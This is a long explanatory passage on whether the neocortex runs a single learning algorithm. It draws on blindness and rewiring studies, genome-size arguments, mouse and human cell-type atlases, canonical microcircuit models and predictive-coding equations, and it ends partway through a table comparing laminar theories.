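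Makin and Krakauer think most of the reliable effects of blindness are in higher visual areas, which may not be purely visual in anyone. One such area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and, in blind people, to models of hands that they explore by touch. In another region, the activity patterns that different sounds produce in blind people resemble the patterns that pictures of the same kinds of object produce in sighted people. Researchers can also extract some information about sounds from this region in sighted people. Makin and Krakauer therefore think that blindness strengthens existing inputs and that these areas keep doing the same job.

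Their most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts, which surgeons removed as late as age 12 in some cases. The children could see something immediately after surgery, and they were susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. This would be surprising if their visual cortex had spent years taking on another function. But the children may have had a little vision before the operation, which could have helped their visual cortex develop normally.

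Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganisation, in the sense of a cortical area acquiring a new kind of computation, does not happen at any age. This is compatible with cortical uniformity, which requires only that areas learn in the same way from whatever inputs, connections and training signals they have, not that they can freely exchange functions. For example, visual cortex does not gain the connections of touch cortex when a person loses their eyes, so the two areas could learn in the same way and still compute different things.

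Researchers can temporarily silence a patch of cortex by cooling it. In three cats deafened shortly after birth, cooling a higher auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds almost abolished their ability to locate lights on the side opposite the cooled area. The same cooling did not affect vision in hearing cats. Cooling primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, which Makin and Krakauer take as evidence that low-level sensory cortex can't switch to another sense. But primary auditory cortex did support vision in the rewired ferrets, which, unlike the deaf cats, had fibres running from the eyes into the auditory thalamus. This difference in wiring could explain the different results without any difference in algorithm.

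Hamsters that lose their eyes at birth fit this explanation. They grow new fibres from an auditory part of the midbrain to the visual thalamus, and Desgent and Ptito report that 63% of the neurons in the hamsters' primary visual cortex respond to sound. This figure doesn't show whether the responses are useful to the hamsters.

Makin and Krakauer's own explanation is also closer to Mountcastle's than it first appears, because they think many areas perform general computations on input from more than one sense. But they disagree with him about why areas differ. They think genes largely determine each area's structure, and that this structure limits what the area can ever compute. For example, one area specialises in bodies, whether seen or touched. Its specialisation could come from its local circuitry, as they would expect, or from innate connections to other areas that deal with the body,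 as Byrnes's version allows. The current evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Early damage and language

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children can talk and walk afterwards, which seems surprising if each area has its own algorithm. But they usually lose half their visual field and have poor control of the hand opposite the affected hemisphere.

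Makin and Krakauer report that most people who have strokes around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, so even in a young cortex, spare tissue can't take over just any function. Language is a partial exception. Some children with strokes in the left hemisphere, which usually handles most language processing, grow up with normal language abilities. Brain scans show that they process language in areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual ones on the left. A person born without a left temporal lobe, a region important for language, also uses these right-hemisphere areas.

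However, the mirror-image areas also respond to language in most healthy people, though less strongly. Strokes on the right side around birth impair language development too. The children may therefore be relying more on areas that already had a part in language. Language that developed in an area that normally has nothing to do with it would be much better evidence for uniformity.

The failures to recover aren't clear evidence against uniformity either. A stroke can destroy long-range fibres as well as cortex, and an area can't learn from signals it doesn't receive. Removing a hemisphere causes blindness in half the visual field for the same reason. Signals from each half of the field go to the opposite hemisphere, so the remaining hemisphere receives signals from only one half.

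### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

If every area runs the same algorithm, the different functions of adult areas need explaining. Byrnes thinks the areas learn these functions, starting from outputs that are useless to the animal. In his view, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch in this sense.

Genes can still contribute by supplying the learning algorithm itself. Some artificial networks for recognising images, for example, are built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they still have to learn which patterns matter.

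Learning from scratch also doesn't imply uniformity. Byrnes points out that 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still all learn from scratch. Evidence that the cortex learns from scratch makes uniformity more plausible, but a synthesis might still have to cover a very large number of algorithms.

Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If their cortex is useless, other parts of the brain must control everything useful they do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that it gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. They think child development researchers have often credited the cortex with things the brainstem does. The brainstem can do a lot without the cortex. In mice, for example, it has a circuit that detects approaching birds,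 connected directly to one that makes the mouse run away.

Still, a newborn's cortex could already be analysing sights and sounds usefully even if it doesn't control movement. And if the cortex is useful at birth, it might have learned in the womb, where there are already sounds and movements to learn from. Newborn behaviour is therefore consistent with Byrnes's view, but it is a fairly weak test of it.

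His other main piece of evidence is random wiring at a very small scale. Some brain circuits spread their input over many tiny cells, each of which combines a few input lines. With 30 lines there are 4,060 possible groups of three, and a few of those combinations may be useful. If each cell's combination is random, genes can't specify which of these cells the next cells in the circuit should respond to, so the next cells have to learn it.

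The argument is sound wherever the wiring really is random, as in the cerebellum and the fruit fly's learning centre. Byrnes extends it to the cortex because many areas have similar small cells in layer 4, where much of the input from the thalamus arrives. But he admits he can't be sure the wiring there is random, and motor cortex has very little of this layer.

### Edges before sight

Animals reared without sight still have edge-tuned neurons, which seems to be a direct counterexample to learning from scratch. Byrnes replies that spontaneous waves in the retina could serve as training data. A wave's moving front is something like a moving edge, so a learning algorithm could pick up the tuning from waves before the animal has seen anything.

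Some evidence supports this. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less coordinated have abnormal responses in visual cortex and fail to track moving stripes. But the mutation might do harm in other ways, and the waves could be necessary for normal development without the cortex learning anything specific from them.

Sharma and colleagues explain why rearing animals without sight can't settle the question. Covering the eyes reduces activity in general, so it can't show whether the pattern of the activity matters. Researchers also often start after some tuning to edges already exists. The rewired ferrets avoid both problems because their auditory cortex received visual input, which is patterned differently from its usual input, before most of the connections had formed. It's hard to see why auditory cortex would have evolved an innate map of visual edges, so the ferrets are better evidence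 for learning from scratch than any finding about newborns.

On the other side, Sharma and colleagues note that the bands of cells favouring one eye or the other can develop even when researchers remove the retina's input early. Makin and Krakauer cite a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity during development. This shows that genes can build visual circuits, but fish have no neocortex, so it remains unclear how much of the mammalian cortex genes build in the same way.

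Development probably sets up some of the cortex's wiring, and activity shapes the rest. Engineers can leave the developmental part out of a reconstruction if a network with random starting weights learns vision from about as much experience as a kitten needs. If the network needs a thousand times as much, the initial wiring provided by evolution may be an essential part of the algorithm, and someone will have to work out what it contains.

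### The case for many computations

Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued against a single cortical computation in "The atoms of neural computation", a short 2014 article in *Science*. They pointed out that the long search for one canonical circuit had not led to agreement, and suggested looking for a broad set of reusable operations, comparable to the basic instructions of a computer processor. For example, some circuits might recognise patterns, while others hold information for a few seconds or control where it is sent. Different cortical areas could combine different operations.

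Structural differences between areas make it plausible that the cortex uses more than one learning algorithm. Layer 4 is prominent in visual cortex and hard to find in motor cortex. Primary visual cortex in primates has more than the usual six layers. Areas also differ in neuron shape, connectivity and gene expression.

Differences in what adult cortical areas compute are weak evidence about how they learned to compute it, just as a network's trained weights are weak evidence about the code that trained it.

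The operations that Marcus, Marblestone and Dean describe could be learned, or some could be innate. For example, holding information for several seconds may need a special circuit that learning can use but can't create. In that case, the cortical algorithm would include a list of such circuits, and a reconstruction would have to find every one that matters. This would be more work than finding a single algorithm, though a list of 30 circuits shared by all areas would still be much shorter than 180 separate programs.

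### How to tell one algorithm from many

The claim that the cortex runs one algorithm with many settings is testable only if it limits what a setting can change. If a setting could choose which program runs, any collection of programs would count as one algorithm. Settings could be allowed to change connections, training signals, and numbers such as layer sizes and learning rates, but not to add new procedures. If each of the 180 areas needed 20 such numbers, the whole cortex would need 3,600, plus a map of its connections and training signals.

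Engineers could then build a model that learns as visual and auditory cortex do, and try to make it learn as prefrontal cortex does by changing only the permitted settings. If this worked for prefrontal cortex and several other areas they hadn't used to design the model, it would be good evidence for one algorithm. If every new area needed new code, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean would probably be right. Nobody can run this test properly yet, because it requires a good model of learning in at least one area.

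Experimenters could do a cruder version sooner by repeating the ferret surgery but sending visual input to an area outside the primary sensory areas. If neurons in prefrontal cortex became tuned to edges, that would be strong evidence for a shared algorithm, because that area starts out so different from visual cortex. A failure would be harder to interpret, because prefrontal cortex might have a different algorithm or the same one with settings unsuited to vision.

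## What do the genome and cell-type atlases say about how complicated the algorithm is?

Byrnes's argument for a short specification starts from the size of the genome. DNA has four letters, so each position can hold at most 2 bits, and one copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion positions:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

An adult human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing one bit for each, enough to mark it as strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording where each synapse leads would take far more, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. So the genome can't contain a list of an adult's connections.

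Learning is only one possible source of the wiring detail that a genome can't list synapse by synapse. Some of the detail is chance, and some could come from rules that each cover millions of connections, such as "cells of this type contact cells of that type nearby". By recent counts, a mouse brain has about 5,000 types of cell. A table with a yes or no for every ordered pair of types would need 25 million bits, or about 3 megabytes, which fits easily in a genome. The brain could therefore start out with intricate wiring even though the genome can't specify each synapse.

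The genome also sets only a loose limit on the algorithm. Its 775 megabytes would fill about 19 million lines of computer code at 40 characters a line. Byrnes points out that the same genome has to describe hair follicles and everything else in the body. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves only about a tenth of it, or about 2 million lines. Nobody knows how to measure what share of those lines describes how the cortex learns. If it were a thousandth, which is a guess, the algorithm would run to about 2,000 lines, and one good programmer could write it.

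Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. In line with this, *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared one region of the temporal lobe across primates and found that only a few hundred genes had a distinctively human pattern of activity. An earlier primate's cortex may therefore have needed few changes to become a human one. This is encouraging for using monkey data, but the part of the algorithm that people share with monkeys could still be long.

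### Why a short algorithm can be hard to find

Suppose a patch of cortex has 20 types of neuron, and the synapses from each type to every type, including itself, follow one of two learning rules. That makes 400 ordered pairs of types, so 400 bits are enough to record which rule each pair follows. This is 50 bytes, about the length of a postal address. But there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or roughly 10¹²⁰, which is far too many to test one by one.

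A real search would be easier, because experiments can settle some pairs directly and the pairs probably didn't evolve independently. How much easier depends on the experiments, and knowing in advance that the answer fits in 50 bytes barely helps.

It's also hard to compare the length of a genome with the length of a program, because each depends on something else to read it. A programmer can sort a list with a single word, but only if the language already includes a sorting procedure. DNA likewise needs the machinery already present in a fertilised egg, which copies genes into RNA and builds proteins from them.

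That machinery probably holds little information about the cortex in particular, since yeast has much the same machinery without having a brain. Physics and chemistry contribute more. A gene gives the order of the amino acids in a protein, and the chain then folds into its working shape largely by itself. If that shape affects how synapses change, an engineer has to write down what the protein does, and the DNA contains no such description. So an engineer's version of the algorithm could in principle be longer than the genome's. It will more likely be much shorter, because a program doesn't have to grow, feed or repair itself.

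### How to count types of cell

We can also estimate how complicated the cortex is by counting its parts. Almost every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a neuron and a skin cell use different genes. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so the RNA in a cell shows which genes it is using.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, dissected the brains of 317 mice region by region and separated the cells with an enzyme. They sequenced the RNA of about 7 million cells, then discarded roughly 3 million that were damaged or mixed with debris. They represented each remaining cell as a list of numbers, one per gene. Software grouped cells with similar lists, then kept splitting the groups until the remaining differences fell below a threshold the researchers had chosen. Each final group,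 called a cluster, is a candidate transcriptomic cell type, meaning a set of cells that are similar in the genes they use.

They sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters and grouped those into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. Separating cells loses the information about where each one was, so they also cut another brain into thin slices and labelled the RNA of 500 genes in place. Every subclass of neuron was confined to a particular part of the brain.

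Two other groups got similar totals. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sequenced 4.4 million nuclei instead of whole cells, kept splitting groups as long as at least three marker genes could tell them apart, and found 4,998 clusters. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, reported about 5,200. The match between Zhang's total and Yao's is weaker evidence, because the two teams shared data and Zhang's team chose its genes to distinguish the clusters Yao's team had found.

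### Where the types are

Yao and colleagues sorted nearly all the neurons into six broad groups, which overlap slightly:

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, in the cortex (including the hippocampus and olfactory areas) | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory, in the cortex, striatum and nearby structures | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, in the thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
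| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory, in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The last two groups together have 2,471 clusters, while the cortex has at most 1,568. That upper limit counts every inhibitory cluster in the second group, though many of them don't belong to the cortex. Langlieb and colleagues also found the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two main parts of the hindbrain.

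Human brains show the same contrast. Kimberly Siletti and her colleagues surveyed more than 3 million nuclei and found 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, with high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain, according to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cerebral cortex. Siletti said that her team was "a bit surprised", and that the result probably reflects the complexity of the brainstem's circuits. However, the tissue came from only three men, apart from one sample of motor cortex from a woman, according to Scientific American.

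Marblestone, in Asterisk, takes the mouse counts as support for Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. A learning subsystem needs a generic, partly random scaffold and an algorithm that fills in the details from experience. A steering subsystem has to contain the instincts themselves, and a circuit for mating has little in common with one for fleeing predators. If Byrnes is right, evolution should have made many specialised cell types for the hypothalamus and brainstem and reused a smaller set in the cortex. The counts fit this prediction and could have contradicted it, so they give his theory some support.

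### How solid the contrast is

The total number of types depends heavily on where researchers stop splitting, so a claim that the brain has 5,000 types of cell shouldn't be given much weight. The Allen Institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types* divides the same human data into 31, 461 or 3,313 groups, depending on the level. *A global view of aging and Alzheimer's pathogenesis-associated cell population dynamics* reports 359 subclusters in the mouse brain, while Yao and colleagues found about 15 times as many with a different method and different data.

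The contrast between regions depends less on how finely cells are classified. The midbrain and hindbrain groups in the table have 4.8 times as many clusters as the excitatory cortical group, and 4.2 times as many subclasses, which require much larger differences between cells.

Uneven sampling could also create a false contrast. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled the neocortex most thoroughly and took only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a count from its data would overstate how many types the cortex has relative to those regions. The mouse atlas has a similar bias, but Yao and colleagues still found fewer clusters in the cortex, even though they sequenced far more cells there than in other regions. Large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were also more likely to be damaged and discarded, so the true difference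 may be bigger than the table shows.

A harder problem is that types grade into one another. When the team held back some cells and used software to reassign them, 87% of the cells from a typical cluster were returned to it, compared with 98% for a typical subclass. The team acknowledges that some clusters may not be real types. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are also more alike than those in the cortex, so the boundaries are least certain in the regions with the most clusters. In human brains, *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes "splatter neurons", which are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. They use genes typical of both excitatory and inhibitory cells and don't separate cleanly into groups.

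Some pairs of clusters might also be one cell type in two states. Yao and colleagues checked the most obvious cause, time of day, by including over a million cells from mice in the dark half of their day. With one tiny exception, these cells fell into the same subclasses as cells from the light half, so time of day explains little of the variety. Langlieb and colleagues think researchers still need to compare animals facing different challenges to learn which clusters are permanent.

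### Few types does not mean a simple circuit

The contrast is probably real, but it doesn't follow that the cortical algorithm is simple. The thalamus and habenula have only 148 clusters of excitatory neurons, the fewest in the table, and Marblestone doesn't include the thalamus among the main parts of the learning subsystem. A region can evidently have few cell types for reasons unrelated to learning. Yao and colleagues suggest that evolution has largely preserved the many dedicated circuits in the older, lower parts of the brain because they handle survival, while the upper parts have expanded and diversified more quickly. This explanation is compatible with Byrnes's theory, but it doesn't require the cortex to be generic.

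The regional totals also don't show how the types are mixed. The hypothalamus and brainstem consist largely of small clumps of neurons, each with its own function. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many of these clumps. The hypothalamus has a high total because it contains many separate circuits, whereas a cortical area has many types side by side in the same tissue. Writing down the cortical algorithm requires understanding how those types work together, and by that measure the cortex is more complicated than many instinct circuits.

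Byrnes can accept this, because one complicated circuit repeated across the whole cortex is still only one circuit to work out. But his argument then depends on areas repeating the same circuit, and the regional totals can't show whether they do.

### Are the parts the same in every cortical area?

Comparisons between areas are better evidence on that point. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, sequenced nuclei from eight areas of human cortex, chosen to cover the range of cortical structure. All eight had the same 24 broad subclasses of cells. The proportions of excitatory subclasses varied greatly between areas, in line with differences in what the areas connect to, and gene activity changed steadily from the front of the cortex to the back.

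This is close to what cortical uniformity predicts, since a setting could control proportions. The exception is primary visual cortex, which has some excitatory types that the other areas lack. These are in layer 4, where signals from the eyes arrive. We can't tell from RNA alone whether they are ordinary layer 4 cells adjusted for a very large input or cells that do something no other area does.

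Measurements from adult cells may also underestimate what the genes contribute. A gene that guided a growing axon to its target can become inactive once the connection has formed. The review *Cortical Cartography* describes studies of 11 cortical areas at 15 ages, from the embryo to late adulthood. Many areas had distinct patterns of gene activity early on, then became more alike. The exceptions were primary visual cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex, which are at opposite ends of the cortical sheet.

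A newer atlas, *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025), maps more than 18 million cells in slices of human fetal cortex and shows where such differences appear before birth. Cell types change gradually from front to back across most of the cortex, but a sharp border already separates primary visual cortex from its neighbour about halfway through pregnancy. The fetus has seen nothing by then, so visual experience can't have created the border, and either genes or signals from elsewhere in the developing brain must be responsible.

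This makes at least one area partly special from the start. It doesn't contradict learning from scratch in Byrnes's sense, since genes could produce different cell types without supplying any useful knowledge. But if the special cells help the visual cortex learn from as little experience as it does, engineers who built a model from only the adult cell types common to all areas would leave out something important.

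### From a cell's genes to what it does

To use cell types in a theory of learning, we also need to know whether cells that use similar genes behave alike. Patch-seq tests this one cell at a time. An experimenter seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron, records how it fires, then draws out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA. A dye that enters through the same pipette later reveals the neuron's shape.

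In 2021 Federico Scala and his colleagues published Patch-seq results for more than 1,300 neurons in mouse motor cortex. The broad families of neurons differed clearly in shape and firing. Within a family, types with similar gene expression tended to look and fire alike, often with no clear boundary between them. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) uses Patch-seq data to link types defined by gene expression to shapes and firing patterns in a map of the mouse brain.

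The partial match slightly favours a simple algorithm, because a modeller may be able to treat a whole family as one part whose properties vary smoothly. But two neurons with the same shape and firing pattern could still differ in how their synapses change during learning.

Langlieb and colleagues found a hint that excitatory and inhibitory neurons might adjust their connections differently. When a neuron becomes more active, it switches on hundreds of genes. Some of these responses are shared across the brain, but others are fairly specific to excitatory or to inhibitory neurons in the region that includes the cortex. Several genes in the inhibitory set help remodel the small spines on which synapses form. If the two kinds of neuron do adjust their connections differently, the cortex has at least two learning rules. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which genes respond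 to activity from the ones that tend to rise together, and did not observe any synapses changing.

Neurons also influence each other through neuropeptides, small protein fragments that can spread beyond a single synapse and act on any nearby cell with the right receptor. Langlieb and colleagues found that 80.9% of the cell types in the mouse brain use at least one neuropeptide gene, and 91.6% have receptors for more than three. Neurons in the hypothalamus, where researchers first discovered many of these peptides, were no more likely to use them than neurons elsewhere.

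Neuropeptide genes are also widely used in the cortex. In 2019 Stephen Smith and his colleagues examined RNA from 22,439 neurons in mouse cortex and found that nearly all of them used at least one neuropeptide gene and at least one neuropeptide receptor gene. Across the neurons, they found 18 neuropeptide genes and 29 receptor genes, which formed 37 matching pairs. A synaptic wiring diagram doesn't show these signalling routes in either the cortex or the worm. A cell may have the RNA for a peptide without releasing it, and many of the signals may only adjust a setting, such as how fast synapses change. But some modellers have proposed that peptides help with credit assignment. If they do, a synthesis would have to include them.

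### What a parts list can settle

The processor that Jonas and Kording studied has only one physical type of transistor, so anyone who judged its complexity by counting types would wrongly conclude that there was almost nothing to explain. Brains also reuse parts. Langlieb and colleagues found close relatives of the cortex's inhibitory neurons in the striatum and hypothalamus, whose circuits are very different from the cortex's.

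The atlases therefore support uniformity better than simplicity. They make it unlikely that each cortical area has its own set of parts, and together with the size of the genome they make it reasonable to look for rules that apply to whole classes of connection. They don't show how many such rules there are. To find out, experimenters would have to measure how synapses change between each pair of cell types. The 24 shared subclasses would give 576 ordered pairs to test, though this is an overestimate because some of the subclasses aren't neurons. If a handful of rules covered all the pairs, the algorithm could be about as short as Byrnes hopes. If most pairs needed their own rule, the description would still fit easily into the genome, but a theorist would have to get hundreds of separate facts right.

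## What does the standard cortical wiring pattern fix, and what does it leave open?

The best-known summary of how cortical cells connect, the canonical microcircuit, began with recordings from 53 neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge (1989), in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, put a fine electrode inside each neuron and gave a brief electric shock to the fibres that carry signals from the thalamus. Every neuron showed some excitation and then 100–200 milliseconds of inhibition, during which it stopped firing. The inhibition peaked after about 28 milliseconds in the deep layers (5 and 6) and after about 110 milliseconds in the superficial layers (2 and 3).

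A model could reproduce these responses with just three populations: superficial pyramidal cells, deep pyramidal cells and inhibitory cells. Each population received signals from the thalamus and connected to the other two. To get the timing right, one kind of inhibition had to be four times as strong on the deep cells as on the superficial ones.

In the model, most of the excitation reaching a cortical neuron comes from other cortical neurons. The thalamus starts the activity, the pyramidal cells amplify it by exciting one another, and inhibition keeps it from growing uncontrollably. When the team applied a drug that blocks one kind of inhibition, the later, cortical part of the excitation grew while the earlier, thalamic part hardly changed, as the model predicted.

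But the model does not learn. Douglas and colleagues adjusted its connection strengths until it behaved like the cat's cortex, then left them fixed. The canonical microcircuit was therefore a proposal about part of the architecture, with no learning rule or training signal.

### The route between the layers

*Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex* (Douglas and Martin, 2004) describes the main excitatory route, which Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel had worked out in cat visual cortex. Thalamic signals arrive mostly in layer 4. Layer 4 excites the superficial layers, which excite layer 5, which excites layer 6, which projects back to layer 4. Douglas and Martin found the same basic pattern in monkey visual, auditory and motor cortex, with some differences from the cat.

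Motor cortex is a harder test of the standard pattern because its layer 4 is hard to find. *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding* (Bastos, Usrey and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in mice that mapped how strongly each layer of motor cortex excites the others. The connection from the superficial layers to layer 5 was the strongest, accounting for a third of the circuit's synaptic current. This route is also prominent in sensory areas.

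By 2015 researchers could identify neurons by their genes and trace where their axons went. Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, therefore organise the wiring by cell class instead of by layer. They sort excitatory neurons into three classes:

- **Intratelencephalic neurons**, in layers 2 to 6, connect cortical areas with each other and with the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex.
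- **Pyramidal tract neurons**, in layer 5, send signals to the brainstem, spinal cord and other distant targets.
- **Corticothalamic neurons**, in layer 6, mainly project to the thalamus.

Activity tends to pass from the intratelencephalic neurons of layer 4 to those of other layers, and then to the pyramidal tract neurons. Little activity passes back the other way. However, every class of neuron also receives signals from outside the local circuit, and most classes send signals out of it. The corticothalamic neurons are still poorly understood. They receive little local input, and most of them hardly fire, even during behavior.

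Harris and Shepherd also sort most inhibitory neurons into three classes, named after molecules the cells make. Parvalbumin cells inhibit excitatory neurons near the cell body. Thalamic signals excite them strongly, so inhibition closely follows excitation. Somatostatin cells inhibit the dendrites, including the branches near the brain's surface where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. The third class includes the Vip cells, which mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons and can therefore make excitatory neurons more responsive.

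This wiring looks the same in a mouse's visual and auditory cortex, and running activates the Vip cells in both. Yet running increases the superficial layers' responses to sights and reduces their responses to sounds. Harris and Shepherd compare this to an electronic circuit that can amplify or weaken a signal, depending on the values of its components. They suggest that cortical areas differ mostly in quantities like these. If so, a diagram showing only which cell classes connect isn't enough to predict even whether a response goes up or down.

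### What the MICrONS map found

The MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) project was supposed to supply much more detail. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched it in 2016 to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex's algorithms.

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes recordings from the mouse's primary visual cortex and three higher visual areas while it watched videos. For a recorded neuron, the researchers could look up how it had responded and find many of its synapses in the microscope images.

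*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons that respond to similar features connect more often than the closeness of their axons and dendrites would predict. This holds within layers, between layers and between areas, including for feedback connections. Responding to the same part of the scene doesn't make neurons more likely to connect in this way. The cells that any one neuron contacts also respond more similarly to each other than this pairwise preference would produce. A companion study found that inhibitory neurons preferentially connect to particular types of excitatory cell.

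The researchers also trained artificial networks with recurrent connections on a simple classification task, and the same two excitatory patterns appeared at similar strengths. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing random ones, so connections between similar units probably help the network classify. But engineers normally train such networks by backpropagation, and a rule that strengthens synapses between cells that fire together could plausibly produce a similar pattern.

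The programme has contributed much more to neuroscience than to machine learning. In 2019 members of one MICrONS team trained an image-recognition network while penalising it for representing images too differently from mouse visual cortex. The network handled noisy images better than ordinary networks did, but the improvement came from recordings of neural activity and not from the map of synapses, which wasn't finished. No widely used learning algorithm seems to have come from the map so far.

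### Predictive coding in equations

Predictive coding is probably the most popular proposal for what the canonical microcircuit computes. Suppose a lower level of the cortex reports a number *x*, such as the brightness of a patch. A higher level holds an estimate *μ* of whatever caused it, such as the strength of the light. A connection of strength *w* turns the estimate into a prediction, and a still higher level expects *μ* to have the value *m*. There are two errors:

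*e*₁ = *x* − *wμ*

*e*₂ = *μ* − *m*

The first is the part of the input that the estimate fails to predict. The second is how far the estimate has moved from what the level above expects. Each error has a precision, *p*₁ or *p*₂, which is high when the corresponding signal is reliable. The network tries to reduce the weighted total of the squared errors:

*F* = ½(*p*₁*e*₁² + *p*₂*e*₂²)

Taking the slope of *F* with respect to *μ* gives the rule for updating the estimate:

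change in *μ* = *a*(*w* × *p*₁*e*₁ − *p*₂*e*₂)

where *a* is a small step size. Errors from below push the estimate towards the input, and the other error pulls it back towards the expectation.

For example, let *x* = 10, *w* = 2 and *m* = 3, with both precisions at 1 and *a* = 0.1. The estimate starts at 3, so the prediction is 6 and the first error is 4. The estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 3.8. The prediction is then 7.6, the errors are 2.4 and 0.8, and the next step raises the estimate to 4.2. It settles at 4.6, where the prediction is 9.2 and the two influences balance. If the input were four times as reliable (*p*₁ = 4), the estimate would settle at about 4.88, and the prediction would be closer to 10.

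None of this is learning in the sense of changing synapses. The network has only worked out what it is looking at. Taking the slope of *F* with respect to *w* gives a learning rule:

change in *w* = *b* × *p*₁*e*₁ × *μ*

With *b* = 0.01 and the settled values above, *w* rises from 2 to about 2.04, so the same estimate gives a prediction of about 9.4 instead of 9.2. The rule uses only the activity of the two cells that the synapse connects, which is one reason some theorists see predictive coding as a substitute for backpropagation.

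Bastos and colleagues use a more general version that replaces *w* with nonlinear functions and adds estimates of how hidden conditions change over time, so the network can track a moving object. However, their equations update only the estimates. Even if their account of the microcircuit is completely right, it describes how the cortex perceives but not how its synapses learn.

### Fitting the equations to the layers

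Bastos and colleagues connect the equations to the anatomy by starting with where long-range axons come from. In primates, connections to higher areas come mostly from the superficial layers, and connections to lower areas mostly from the deep ones. Predictive coding passes errors up and predictions down, so Bastos and colleagues assign errors to the superficial pyramidal cells and predictions to the deep ones. Excitatory cells in layer 4 receive the errors from the level below.

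The other assignments have less support. The excitatory interneurons of the superficial layers get the estimates of causes, and the inhibitory interneurons there get the estimates of changing conditions. The remaining cells, the inhibitory ones in layer 4, get the errors about those conditions "for symmetry".

They then compare this scheme with measured connections in the cortex and find nearly every connection it needs, which they call a remarkable correspondence. The two missing connections lead to the inhibitory cells of layer 4, although other anatomical work shows feedback from the deep layers to layer 4.

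The match is less impressive because they made the assignments after seeing the wiring, and they admit that many other arrangements are possible. For example, feedback could come directly from the superficial cells that hold the estimates, since feedback between neighbouring areas does come from both superficial and deep layers. Harris and Shepherd report that in mouse visual cortex, the cells that project forwards and those that project backwards can sit side by side in layers 2 and 3.

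The scheme predicts that activity should be slower in deep cells than in superficial ones, because deep cells add up errors over time, which smooths out rapid changes. If superficial cells fluctuated equally strongly at 15 and 60 cycles per second, the faster fluctuation would be only a quarter as strong as the slower one in the deep cells. Recordings do show more fast activity in superficial layers and more slow activity in deep ones. But any circuit whose deep cells accumulate signals from superficial cells would show this difference, whether or not the signals were errors.

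The scheme needs feedback predictions to cancel input, but long-range cortical axons are almost all excitatory. Bastos and colleagues suggest that feedback excites inhibitory cells in layer 1, which then inhibit the superficial pyramidal cells. They cite experiments that cooled a motion-sensitive area in monkeys while recording from lower visual areas. With a large stimulus, cooling increased the average response in primary visual cortex, as expected if it removed a prediction. With a small stimulus, cooling reduced responses in the lower areas. The theory can explain why a small, isolated stimulus would be hard to predict, but not so easily why removing feedback would weaken the response to it.

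### Four accounts of the same layers

Other theorists have interpreted the same anatomy differently. In papers from 2017 to 2019, Hawkins's group assigned parts of the thousand-brains theory to cortical layers. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and neuroscientist at Boston University, has developed laminar models of vision since the 1990s, in which feedback strengthens the input it matches. Dileep George and Hawkins published a theory in 2009 in which the microcircuit calculates probabilities.

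George later developed a more detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits with colleagues at Vicarious, starting from a working vision system. In that theory a column represents one feature, and its layers combine evidence for the feature from below, from neighbouring columns and from above. The 2009 version gives each layer a simpler role, so it is easier to compare with the others:

| Layer | Predictive coding (Bastos and colleagues) | Thousand-brains theory | Grossberg's laminar models | George and Hawkins (2009) |
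|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Pyramidal cells send errors up; interneurons hold estimates | Represents the whole object; columns vote through sideways connections | Joins edges into contours through sideways connections | Recognises sequences of patterns and reports them upwards |
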